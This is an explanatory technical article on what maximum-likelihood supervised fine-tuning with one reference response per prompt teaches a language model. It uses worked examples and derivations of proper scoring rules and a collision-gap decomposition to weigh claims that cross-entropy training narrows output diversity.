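# What maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on one reference response per prompt teaches a model

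## Fine-tuning on demonstrations: the loss, the data and how diversity is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with written responses. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. SFT datasets typically have one response per prompt, written by a hired annotator or another model, although many other responses would often have been just as good. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from such data, and especially about whether its answers are less varied than those of the people it imitates.

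SFT starts from a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues a user's text instead of answering it. If the user asks a question, the model may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Preference training follows SFT and uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgements and use it to score the assistant's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Some pipelines end with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths or code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch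 and colleagues, 2025) documents a pipeline of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Not all developers follow this sequence. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek put specialist models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained a single student to match the token probabilities of more than ten of them on text the student had generated. Some base models have also already trained on instructions. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in a late phase of base training. Because a finished assistant has been through several stages, nobody can attribute its habits to SFT without examining the intermediate versions.

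### The loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt *x* and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response *y* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and y with the subscript "<t" stands for the part of the response before position *t*. The last token is a special marker that ends the response. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. Long responses have very small probabilities, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

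The response that the dataset pairs with a prompt is the reference response, or demonstration. For one pair, the SFT loss is minus the log probability of the reference:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the three-token response this comes to about 1.71 with natural logarithms, and it would be zero if the model gave the reference probability one. For a dataset of *N* pairs the loss is the average:

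$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. Minimising it maximises the likelihood of the references, hence the name maximum likelihood. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Escaping the Mode Lottery* for what they call single-response training. If a dataset holds several responses to each prompt, each prompt's term is the average over its responses. Some implementations divide by the number of response tokens instead of the number of pairs, which over a whole dataset rescales the loss without moving its minimum.

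The conventional loss trains the model to predict the response given the prompt, but not to predict the prompt itself. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, gives the usual implementation, which sums the loss over the tokens of the conversation with a weight of one for tokens in the assistant's responses and zero for all others. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also counts the instruction tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens separate weights, partly out of concern that full weight on the response can make a model overfit to common response patterns.

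At each position during training, the model is given the reference's preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. The update raises the probability of the next reference token and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the total probability of the others. The network gives each token a raw score, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is *p* − 1 for the reference token and *p* for any other, where *p* is the token's current probability. The update therefore lowers the score of a good alternative by the same rule as a nonsensical one. This describes the effect of a single prompt-response pair. Training on a whole dataset does not necessarily make the model's outputs less diverse, because other pairs push in other directions and the average loss has a known optimum.

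An epoch is one pass over all the pairs, and developers often train for more than one. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model for two epochs on the Olmo 3 family's own instruction data. A second epoch repeats the same reference responses, so the model still trains on only one answer per prompt.

### Getting a response out of the model

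Training settles the probabilities, and a decoding rule then turns them into text. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, adds it to the response and carries on until the end marker comes up. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token at every step, so it returns the same response each time. Temperature, written τ, adjusts how far sampling leans towards the likeliest tokens:

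$$p_\tau(a \mid h) = \frac{p(a \mid h)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b \mid h)^{1/\tau}}$$

where *a* is a candidate token and *h* is the prompt plus the response so far. At τ = 1 nothing changes. Above 1 the distribution flattens, and as τ approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. At τ = 0.5, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Decoding settings affect any measurement of diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew sixteen outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6, sampling only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. They used the same settings for every model to make the comparison fair, but they therefore measured the diversity of a sharpened version of each model's output distribution.

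Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a conversation model on film subtitles and found that "I don't know" topped its list of replies to "What are you doing?" and to questions about its name and age. They suspected the training objective, but their result is evidence about the decoding method at least as much as about the loss. The lists came from beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs, and only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained the phrase. A reply can be the most probable single reply and still be uncommon, because the specific answers to a question like "How old are you?" split the remaining probability among themselves. The remedy they tested also kept the likelihood-trained models and changed only the rule for choosing a reply.

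### One prompt, many acceptable responses

Asked "What can I cook tonight with eggs and spinach?", one annotator would suggest an omelette, another a frittata and a third an egg curry. Some would write a ten-step recipe and others a single line. A typical dataset contains only one of these responses and doesn't show that the others would have been just as good. Amin and colleagues call pairing one prompt with one response a "quiet convention" that suits classification, where each item has a label, but is a poor fit for open-ended writing.

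Two distributions are relevant to that single record. The population distribution describes the responses that the whole annotator population would write to the prompt if they could answer freely. The dataset distribution is the one that the recorded references are drawn from, after hiring, instructions, editing and filtering. Suppose half the population would say omelette, a quarter frittata and a quarter curry. If the developer picks one of these people at random and records the answer unchanged, the two distributions are the same, even though only one response is recorded.

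Reference responses become unrepresentative when something biases their selection. *Large Language Models* lists unrepresentative labelers and almost entirely English data among the limits of fine-tuning on human examples. A style guide, the written instructions on how a response should read, can also favour one kind of answer. Filtering can introduce bias too. Amin and colleagues prove that keeping candidate responses at random preserves the distribution they came from, whereas keeping those with the highest reward scores generally does not. When models write the references, there may be no annotator population to represent. Karouzos and colleagues report that the roughly 2.3 million SFT examples behind the Think version of Olmo 3 came from two teacher models.

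### Measuring diversity

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible response, and it is zero when one response is certain. Collision probability, Σ *p*², is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical, so a higher value means less diversity. Its reciprocal is the effective number of responses, which is how many equally likely responses would give the same collision probability. The table gives all three measures for the cooking prompt. The last row assumes a hypothetical style guide that tells annotators to suggest the quickest dish.

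| Omelette / frittata / curry | Entropy (bits) | Collision probability | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split: ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 1.58 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| Population: 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.375 | 2.67 |
| Dataset under the style guide: 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.815 | 1.23 |

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide the model's collision probability by that of the target distribution. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse, meaning the model's outputs resemble one another more than draws from the target do. A ratio below 1 is over-dispersion. The ratio depends on the choice of target. A model that perfectly reproduced the last row of the table would score 1 against the dataset and about 2.2 against the population.

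Long responses almost never match word for word, so Skobelev and colleagues also define a softer version of collision probability, the expected similarity of two responses on a scale from zero to one. If an omelette and a frittata count as half alike and the curry counts as completely different from both, the population's collision probability rises from 0.375 to 0.5, and the effective number drops to 2.

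Other studies use measures that need only a batch of outputs:

- Distinct n-grams: the number of different runs of *n* words in the outputs, divided by the total number of such runs (or, in the version that Li and colleagues used, by the total number of words).
- Embedding distance: the average distance between pairs of outputs after a separate network has turned each into a vector meant to capture its meaning.
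- Vendi score: the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of a normalised table of pairwise similarities, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed to equal 1 when all *n* outputs are identical and *n* when they are wholly dissimilar.

The Vendi score is an effective number, like the inverse of collision probability. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the wider family of effective numbers that ecologists use to count species. Friedman and Dieng point out an advantage of the Vendi score over average distance. If outputs fall into equally common, wholly distinct groups, going from four groups to eight doubles the Vendi score but raises the average distance only from 0.75 to about 0.88.

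*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections with controlled diversity. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, was worse than several alternatives at tracking the number of categories, how evenly items were split among them and how far apart the categories were. But each collection held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for sixteen answers to one question.

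Distinct n-grams measure lexical diversity, or variety of wording, while embedding distance is meant to measure semantic diversity, or variety of meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the difference with the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of human answers varies in meaning and includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really". In another set, "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" make the same point in different words. Across 200 such sets, human raters could distinguish those with varied meanings from those with uniform ones, but counting distinct n-grams did not separate them. Tevet and Berant also found that settings such as temperature mostly change form rather than content. The two kinds of diversity can even move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues report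 that wording stayed as varied or became more varied in fine-tuned Olmo 3 models whose responses had converged in meaning.

### Two claims about narrowing

Researchers who find that fine-tuned models give less varied answers offer two explanations, which are easy to confuse. One is that the loss function itself reduces variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that cross-entropy training on small datasets makes a model neglect rare patterns in the data and forget some of the range it had from pretraining. They call the drop in diversity an inherent characteristic of the standard SFT pipeline.

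The other claim is that the training data already had little diversity and the model learned to reproduce them faithfully. Karouzos and colleagues lean toward this view. In their account, the output of two similar teachers is a low-entropy target, and maximum likelihood trains the model to match it. Skobelev and colleagues go further and deny that SFT is inherently biased toward less or more diversity, since a model trained on limited data can end up either less or more varied than its target.

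Both claims can be true at once, and either can explain why a fine-tuned model is less varied than its base model. Comparing those two models, as Klypa and Cherednichenko do, therefore cannot distinguish between the claims. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its own training data is a better test. The model's collision probability should exceed that of the dataset distribution if the loss reduces diversity, and match it if the loss copies the data faithfully, however much both differ from the population. But a collision requires two responses to the same prompt, and a dataset with one response per prompt has no such pairs. Skobelev and colleagues avoided this problem by using opinion surveys and programming exercises, where many people had answered the same question.

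## Theory: why one sampled response per prompt can teach a whole distribution

A model can learn how much the answers to a prompt would vary even when its training data has only one response per prompt. This is partly because of a property of the cross-entropy loss that statisticians have known since at least the 1950s, and partly because neural networks apply what they learn from one prompt to similar prompts.

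### The optimum of the expected loss

Write *d*(*y* | *x*) for the dataset distribution, the probability that the recorded reference for prompt *x* is *y*. The developer has only one draw from it per prompt, but it helps to start with the loss averaged over every reference that annotators might have written. For a single prompt, adding and subtracting Σ *d* log *d* splits that average into two parts:

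$$-\sum_y d(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y d(y \mid x)\log d(y \mid x)}_{H(d)} + \underbrace{\sum_y d(y \mid x)\log\frac{d(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

Training can't change H(*d*), the entropy of the dataset distribution. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the dataset distribution to the model, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit that distribution. Minimising the expected loss therefore means minimising the KL divergence.

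The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number *z*, log *z* is at most *z* − 1, with equality only at *z* = 1. Applying this to the ratio of the model's probability to the dataset's gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_y d\,\log\frac{p_\theta}{d} \;\le\; \sum_y d\left(\frac{p_\theta}{d}-1\right) = \sum_y p_\theta - \sum_y d \;\le\; 0$$

where the sums run over the responses that annotators might write. The KL divergence reaches zero only if the model's probability equals the dataset's for every one of them. The expected loss thus has a single optimum, which is the whole dataset distribution, with rare responses at their true rates.

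Suppose 60% of annotators would open their reply to a prompt with a short acknowledgement (A), 30% with the answer itself (B) and 10% with a question (C). The table gives the expected loss for four models in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Model's probabilities for A / B / C | Expected loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.96 |
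| 1 / 0 / 0 | infinite | infinite |

A model that almost always opens with A has a much higher loss than one that picks an opening at random, even though A is the most common choice. The logarithm makes the loss very large when the model gives a tiny probability to something annotators write.

The same reasoning covers whole responses. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the KL divergence also splits into one term per position:

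$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim d}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(d(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

At each position, the model does best by matching how often each next token follows the prompt and the response so far in the dataset distribution.

Statisticians call a loss with this kind of optimum a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term for a forecaster who announces probabilities and receives a score based on the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if the forecaster can maximize their expected score only by announcing their true beliefs. A classic example is the logarithmic score, which is log *p* when an outcome with announced probability *p* occurs. The SFT loss is the negative of this score.

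Forecasters, too, get only one outcome per question. Next year's election will have one result, and nobody can rerun the year to see how often each candidate would win. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Under this score, someone who believes a candidate has a 30% chance of winning still does best, on average, by announcing 30%.

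Some plausible scores lack this property. If the score were the probability itself instead of its logarithm, an honest forecast of the three openings would score 0.46 on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), whereas putting everything on A would score 0.60. Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score is improper and encourages forecasters to exaggerate the most likely outcomes. Training on it would cause mode collapse even with unlimited data. They also discuss the zero-one score, which rewards a forecast only if its most likely outcome occurs. The models with 0.6 and 0.98 on A do equally well under that score, so training on it would not prevent mode collapse.

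Gneiting and Raftery also report a 1979 result by Bernardo about scoring rules that depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Bernardo showed that, under regularity conditions, every proper rule of this kind is the logarithmic score up to a scaling factor and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. The SFT loss likewise depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference response, so a developer who wants a loss with this property that also recovers the dataset distribution has essentially no alternative to the logarithmic score.

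Skobelev and colleagues turn the result into a guarantee about diversity. They prove that the collision probabilities of the model and its target differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence:

$$|C(p_\theta) - C(d)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

The three openings have a collision probability of 0.46, so a model within 0.01 nats of the minimum loss must have a collision probability between 0.36 and 0.56. The bound also holds for the softer version of collision probability that counts similar responses as partial matches. But it is of little use for long responses, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. A mismatch of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 300 tokens, which gives a bound of 1.7 on the difference between two collision probabilities, when the difference can't exceed 1 anyway.

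### One reference gives an unbiased gradient

Nobody can compute the expected loss from a dataset with one reference per prompt. Training doesn't require it, because each update only has to be right on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

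The gradient from one randomly drawn reference is an unbiased estimate of the gradient from all possible references. Amin and colleagues prove this for a developer who randomly keeps *K* responses from a larger pool. The expected gradient is the same for every *K*, including *K* = 1, so keeping more responses per prompt doesn't change what the model learns on average. It only makes the updates less noisy, because the gradient's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*.

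The three openings show how individual updates balance. Under the update rule given earlier, the raw score of the reference's opening rises by 1 − *p* times the step size, and the score of each other opening falls by its own *p* times the step size. Suppose the model has already reached probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three openings. The table shows the push on each score from each possible reference.

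| Opening in the reference | Share of references | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 30% | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 10% | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 − 0.18 − 0.06 = 0. Every reference moves the model, but the movements cancel on average. References that open with C are rare, but each one makes up for this by pushing C up by 0.9, whereas a reference with the common opening A pushes A up by only 0.4.

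Away from this balance point, the average push on each opening is its share of the references minus the model's current probability. If the model gives A too much probability, with 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 for the three openings, the average pushes are −0.3, +0.22 and +0.08, so training makes it more diverse. If it starts with a probability of one third for each opening, the average pushes are +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, and training makes it less diverse. Whether the update rule raises or lowers diversity depends on how the model's probabilities differ from the reference shares.

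At the balance point, the loss is 0.51 nats on a reference that opens with A, 1.20 on one that opens with B and 2.30 on one that opens with C. Weighted by frequency, these average about 0.90, which is the entropy of the split. More training can't bring the average loss on new references below this, because nothing in the prompt shows which kind of annotator wrote the reply. If the loss on the training pairs falls well below 0.90, the model has begun to memorise them.

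Collecting one response per prompt can even be the most efficient use of a fixed number of pairs. Amin and colleagues consider a given model and ask how precisely a dataset estimates its expected loss. With *N* prompts and *K* responses to each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y\mid x}}{NK}$$

where *V* with the subscript *x* measures how much the loss varies between prompts, and *V* with the subscript *y*|*x* how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. Compare 10,000 prompts that have one response each with 2,500 prompts that have four each. Both give 10,000 pairs, and the response term is the same, but the prompt term is four times as large in the smaller set of prompts. Several responses per prompt become worthwhile when responses are much cheaper than prompts, as they are when a model generates them.

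### How single references add up across prompts

So far the argument has averaged over references that annotators might have written, but a real training run has only the ones they did write. If a prompt appears once in the dataset, its one recorded response has a 100% share. The decomposition still holds, with an entropy of zero, and the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that response. A model that could set its probabilities for every prompt separately would therefore fit the data best by memorising each reference.

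A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes its predictions for similar ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 requests for dinner ideas, with different ingredients and wording, and nothing in a request hints at how its annotator would open the reply. Roughly 600 references open with A, 300 with B and 100 with C. As long as the model treats the requests alike, it minimises total loss by predicting the overall split for each one, about 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. To lower the loss further, it would have to memorise which request went with which opening.

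Richard and Lippmann demonstrated this effect in small classifiers long before language models, in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (1991). Each training example had a one-hot label, meaning a one for the correct class and zeros for the rest. They proved that the best output for an input is the average of its labels, which gives the probability of each class. Many researchers at the time had expected a well-trained network to output values near one and zero, like the labels themselves.

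The proof is simple for a single output. If 60% of the examples with a given input belong to the class, an output of *q* has an expected cross-entropy of −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. Expected squared error is also lowest there. The SFT loss differs slightly from this yes-or-no cross-entropy. It matches normalised likelihood, another cost function that Richard and Lippmann discuss, which counts only the output for the correct class and forces the outputs to sum to one.

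In Richard and Lippmann's simulations, the input was a single continuous number. The same value would almost never come up twice, so the networks had one label per input, much as SFT has one response per prompt. In one problem, three classes had overlapping bell-shaped distributions, and the researchers knew the true probability of each class at every point. The networks' outputs matched those probabilities closely, because the networks could learn how common each class was from examples with nearby inputs. The estimates were less accurate when the researchers used less training data or a smaller network. Richard and Lippmann also warned that outputs between zero and one don't necessarily mean a network needs more training, since the classes may overlap.

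Language models have no such simple scale for the distance between prompts. Which prompts they treat as similar depends on what they learned in pretraining and on the fine-tuning data. Near-duplicate prompts are the easiest case, and Amin and colleagues argue that they can partly substitute for several responses to one prompt. A model can also pool responses across prompts that call for different answers. If it doesn't distinguish hurried parents' requests from those of dinner-party hosts, it will learn a mixture of the replies to both groups, and its answers to the parents will be more varied than what annotators wrote for them.

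### Does a one-hot label teach a one-hot distribution?

Several groups that design replacements for cross-entropy argue that the loss itself destroys diversity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this argument in detail in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* to motivate an alternative called GEM. For one prompt and one target token, they describe the update as moving raw score from all the other tokens to the target.

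Li and colleagues object that the flow penalises good alternatives along with bad ones. If the reference is "I like coffee", the update lowers the score of "tea", although "I like tea" would have been just as sensible. They also object that the flow stops only when the other tokens have almost no probability left and the model's distribution has collapsed onto the target.

Researchers still make this argument. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, write that cross-entropy makes a model converge quickly on the single recorded path, which leads to mode collapse. Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TS2*, acknowledge that the loss is strictly proper and recovers the distribution behind the data if the model can represent it. In the next sentence, they say that the same loss drives probability towards the one-hot target and away from plausible alternatives. Both of their statements can be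 true only if the first refers to the distribution that annotators' responses come from and the second refers to the one recorded response.

The argument is correct for a single example repeated many times. If the starting probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.3 and 0.1 for the two other openings, one update of step size 1 on a reference that opens with A raises A's probability to 0.74. Repeating that update moves A's probability towards 1.

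The outcome is different when references vary. Once A has reached 0.74, a reference that opens with C lowers A's score by 0.74 and raises C's by 0.93. Both changes are larger than at the balance point. Averaged over all references, A's score changes by 0.60 − 0.74 = −0.14, which moves A back toward 0.60. The flow stops at the dataset distribution. Similarly, "tea" loses score when a reference says "coffee" and gains score when one says "tea", so its probability settles at the rate at which annotators write it.

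Skobelev and colleagues found that, with plenty of human answers to train on, ordinary SFT increased variety in models that were too uniform and reduced it in models that were too varied. This shows that the loss can spread probability out as well as concentrate it.

The GEM paper's own theory also supports the reply. GEM becomes ordinary cross-entropy when its parameter β is 1. Li and colleagues prove what GEM's optimum is when every response has some probability under the data distribution. At β = 1, that optimum is the data distribution itself. In an appendix, they describe cross-entropy as a way to match distributions when there is enough data. They still object that fine-tuning datasets are too small and cover too little for the model to match the data distribution.

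That objection is about the amount of data, and it's much stronger than the claim that every update leads towards collapse. Pretraining uses the same loss, and almost every long passage in a pretraining corpus has only one recorded continuation. If one-hot labels were enough to cause collapse, base models would have collapsed too, but Li and colleagues describe pretrained models as naturally diverse. They attribute the difference to the size of pretraining datasets.

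Two parts of their argument still hold when data is scarce. If the dataset has no similar prompts, no other reference offsets the one response the model has seen, and repeated passes move the model towards it. Training also only ever lowers the score of a sensible alternative that no annotator happened to write. With ten dinner requests instead of 1,000, there would be a 35% chance that none of the references opened with C. The best fit to those ten would then give C zero probability, even if the base model had used such openings at a reasonable rate.

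It's unclear how far ordinary fine-tuning goes in this direction. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with cross-entropy for three passes over about 61,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. On held-out examples, the model's next-token distributions still had an average entropy of 0.42, so they were far from fully collapsed. Xu and colleagues, also using UltraFeedback, give a more worrying example. When asked for a single digit, their base model spread its probability over several digits, but after cross-entropy training it put nearly all of it on one. The loss may not be responsible for this, because other language models wrote the UltraFeedback responses. If those models tend to choose the same digit, a model that learned their distribution accurately would too.

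### Conditions for the result

Gneiting and Raftery describe the general case: if the true distribution is among those a model can represent, the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones as the sample grows. Richard and Lippmann add practical requirements, namely enough data, a sufficiently complex network and training examples that reflect the true frequencies. For SFT with one response per prompt, the model will learn the population distribution if four conditions hold:

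1. The developer draws each reference at random from what the population would write, without regard to its content. Otherwise the optimum is still the dataset distribution, but the dataset no longer represents the population. If an editor deleted every reply that opened with C, the model would learn a split of 67% and 33% between A and B. Richard and Lippmann warn of a similar distortion when developers deliberately select examples that a classifier often confuses. The number of annotators matters as well, since 1,000 references by five people mostly reflect the habits of those five.

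2. The dataset has enough related prompts, and the model treats them as related. The number needed depends on how rare a response is. A hundred related prompts would almost certainly include some replies that open with C, but could easily miss an opening that one annotator in 200 uses.

3. The model is able to represent the distribution. If it isn't, training settles on the closest fit as measured by the KL divergence from the data to the model. That measure heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something annotators write.

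4. Training stops near the optimum for the population, before the model memorises individual pairs. The training loss is a poor guide, because memorising lowers it further. The loss on held-out pairs is a better one, since it starts to rise when memorised answers displace other likely responses. One reference per prompt is enough for this check too, as each held-out reference is also a random draw and their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

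## Theory: what finite data, repeated passes and limited capacity do to output entropy

Cross-entropy training recovers the dataset distribution when data is plentiful, the model can represent that distribution, and training stops in time. Real fine-tuning runs only partly meet these conditions. The resulting errors can make a model's outputs more or less varied than its target, and Skobelev and colleagues derive an exact formula for determining which.

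### The collision gap as a sum of three terms

If a developer repeated the whole fine-tuning run many times, each time with newly collected references and a new random seed, each run would give a slightly different model. Here *q̂*(*y*) is the probability that one of these models gives to response *y*, *q̄*(*y*) is the average of *q̂*(*y*) over runs, and *d*(*y*) is the probability of *y* under the dataset distribution. The bias, *b*(*y*) = *q̄*(*y*) − *d*(*y*), is the error that remains after averaging.

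A model's collision probability is the sum of its squared probabilities. The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat q)] = \sum_y \mathrm{Var}(\hat q(y)) + \sum_y \big(d(y)+b(y)\big)^2$$

Expanding the last square and subtracting the target's own collision probability gives the expected collision gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat q)] - C(d) = \underbrace{\sum_y \mathrm{Var}(\hat q(y))}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sum_y b(y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\sum_y d(y)\,b(y)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

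A positive gap is mode collapse, and a negative gap is over-dispersion. Skobelev and colleagues write the formula for the next token at a fixed point in a response, but the same algebra works for any list of possible responses.

The variance term measures how much the models differ from run to run. It can only add to the gap, because the average of the squared probabilities is never less than the square of the average probability. If half the runs give a response a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 0.4, the average is 0.6, which squares to 0.36, but the average of the squares is 0.40. Squared bias measures the error that all the runs share, and it can't be negative either.

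The alignment term is twice the difference between the probability that a response from the average model matches an annotator's and the probability that two annotators' responses match each other. It is positive when the shared error adds probability to responses that are already common, and negative when the error moves probability from common responses to rare ones.

Annotators use the three openings from before 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If every run produces a model with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the variance is zero, the squared bias is 0.065 and the alignment term is +0.14. The gap is then +0.205, which indicates mode collapse. If every run instead gives 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the variance and squared bias are the same, but the alignment term is −0.18, so the gap is −0.115 and the model is over-dispersed.

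Errors always reduce variety for only one target, the one in which all acceptable responses are equally common. The alignment term is then zero, because the errors add up to zero and each gets the same weight, so any remaining error shows up as mode collapse. Requests for a random digit have this kind of target, so they can be used to detect that a model is off target, but not to tell whether its errors lean towards collapse on other prompts.

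### One isolated prompt

Now suppose the prompt has no similar prompts in the dataset and the model memorises its single reference. In 60% of runs the reference opens with A, so the model always does too. In 30% the model always opens with B, and in 10% with C. Averaged over runs, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which match the target exactly. The bias, the squared bias and the alignment term are all zero.

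Yet each of these models gives the same opening every time, so its collision probability is 1, against 0.46 for the target. The variance term accounts for the whole difference:

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.54$$

A procedure can therefore be right on average and still produce a collapsed model every time. This is consistent with the earlier result that one reference gives an unbiased gradient, because unbiasedness is a property of the average over datasets, and a developer has only one dataset.

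If the model pools *n* references from related prompts and copies their shares, the variance of each share falls to *d*(1 − *d*)/*n*, and the expected gap falls to 0.54/*n*. Ten references give an expected collision probability of 0.514, and 1,000 give 0.4605. The same excess affects estimates of human variety from small samples, and Skobelev and colleagues correct for it by counting agreement only between different respondents.

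A pretrained model also starts fine-tuning with existing probabilities, and a short run moves them only part of the way to the reference. The table shows the isolated prompt again, assuming for simplicity that training moves the model a fixed fraction of the way from its starting probabilities to the recorded opening.

| Starting probabilities | Distance moved | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision gap |
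|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 20% | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 60% | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| 0.9 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.09 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Either | 100% | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | +0.54 |

After light training, the gap mostly reflects the starting model, but after heavy training it reflects which reference the developer happened to record. A model that starts out too varied can pass through the right level of diversity before collapsing. Real training is less regular. Skobelev and colleagues found gaps of both signs in small models trained on artificial languages, and the alignment term sometimes changed sign during fine-tuning.

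The formula also helps to assess the two causes of narrowing that Klypa and Cherednichenko propose, which they call "ignorance" (of rare patterns) and "forgetting" (of pretraining). The earlier example illustrates ignorance, since ten references have a 35% chance of including no reply that opens with C. But when they do include one, C's average share is 15%, above its true 10%. A model that copies the shares therefore omits C in some runs and overuses it in others, which is variance. If training also favoured common patterns beyond their share of the data, that would be a bias with positive alignment. High variance would lead different developers' models to settle on different answers, whereas a shared bias would lead them to settle on the same ones.

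Forgetting is a loss of variety relative to the base model. It counts as mode collapse only if the fine-tuning target contains the variety that the model lost.

### Why the gap can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence

The bound that Skobelev and colleagues put on the gap has a short proof. Let *k* be a similarity score between 0 and 1, so that the collision probability is the average of *k* over two independent responses. Exact matching is the special case where *k* is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise. Write *d* ⊗ *d* for the distribution of a pair of responses drawn from the target, and *p* ⊗ *p* for a pair drawn from the model. Then

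$$|C(p) - C(d)| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(d\otimes d,\, p\otimes p) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(d\otimes d\,\|\,p\otimes p)} \;=\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p)}$$

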